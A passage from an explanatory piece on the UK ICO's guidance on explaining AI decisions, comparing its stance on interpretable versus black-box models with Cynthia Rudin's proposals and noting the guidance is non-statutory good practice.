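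The ICO repeats part of her argument about accuracy, advising that careful data preparation and repeated development can improve interpretable models enough to outweigh the advantages of opaque ones. Unlike DARPA's chart, the ICO's list of techniques doesn't rank them by performance. It has 11 techniques under "broadly interpretable" and four under "broadly black box", and the ICO warns that the interpretability of trees and regressions depends on how many inputs they use.

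However, *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. Organizations can therefore legally ignore its preference for interpretable models, as long as they meet their duties under data protection law.

Some firms could comply with Rudin's second proposal with little extra work. A bank that trains an opaque challenger model alongside its interpretable one already has accuracy figures for both. The ICO tells such firms to document the challenger properly but does not ask them to publish the comparison.
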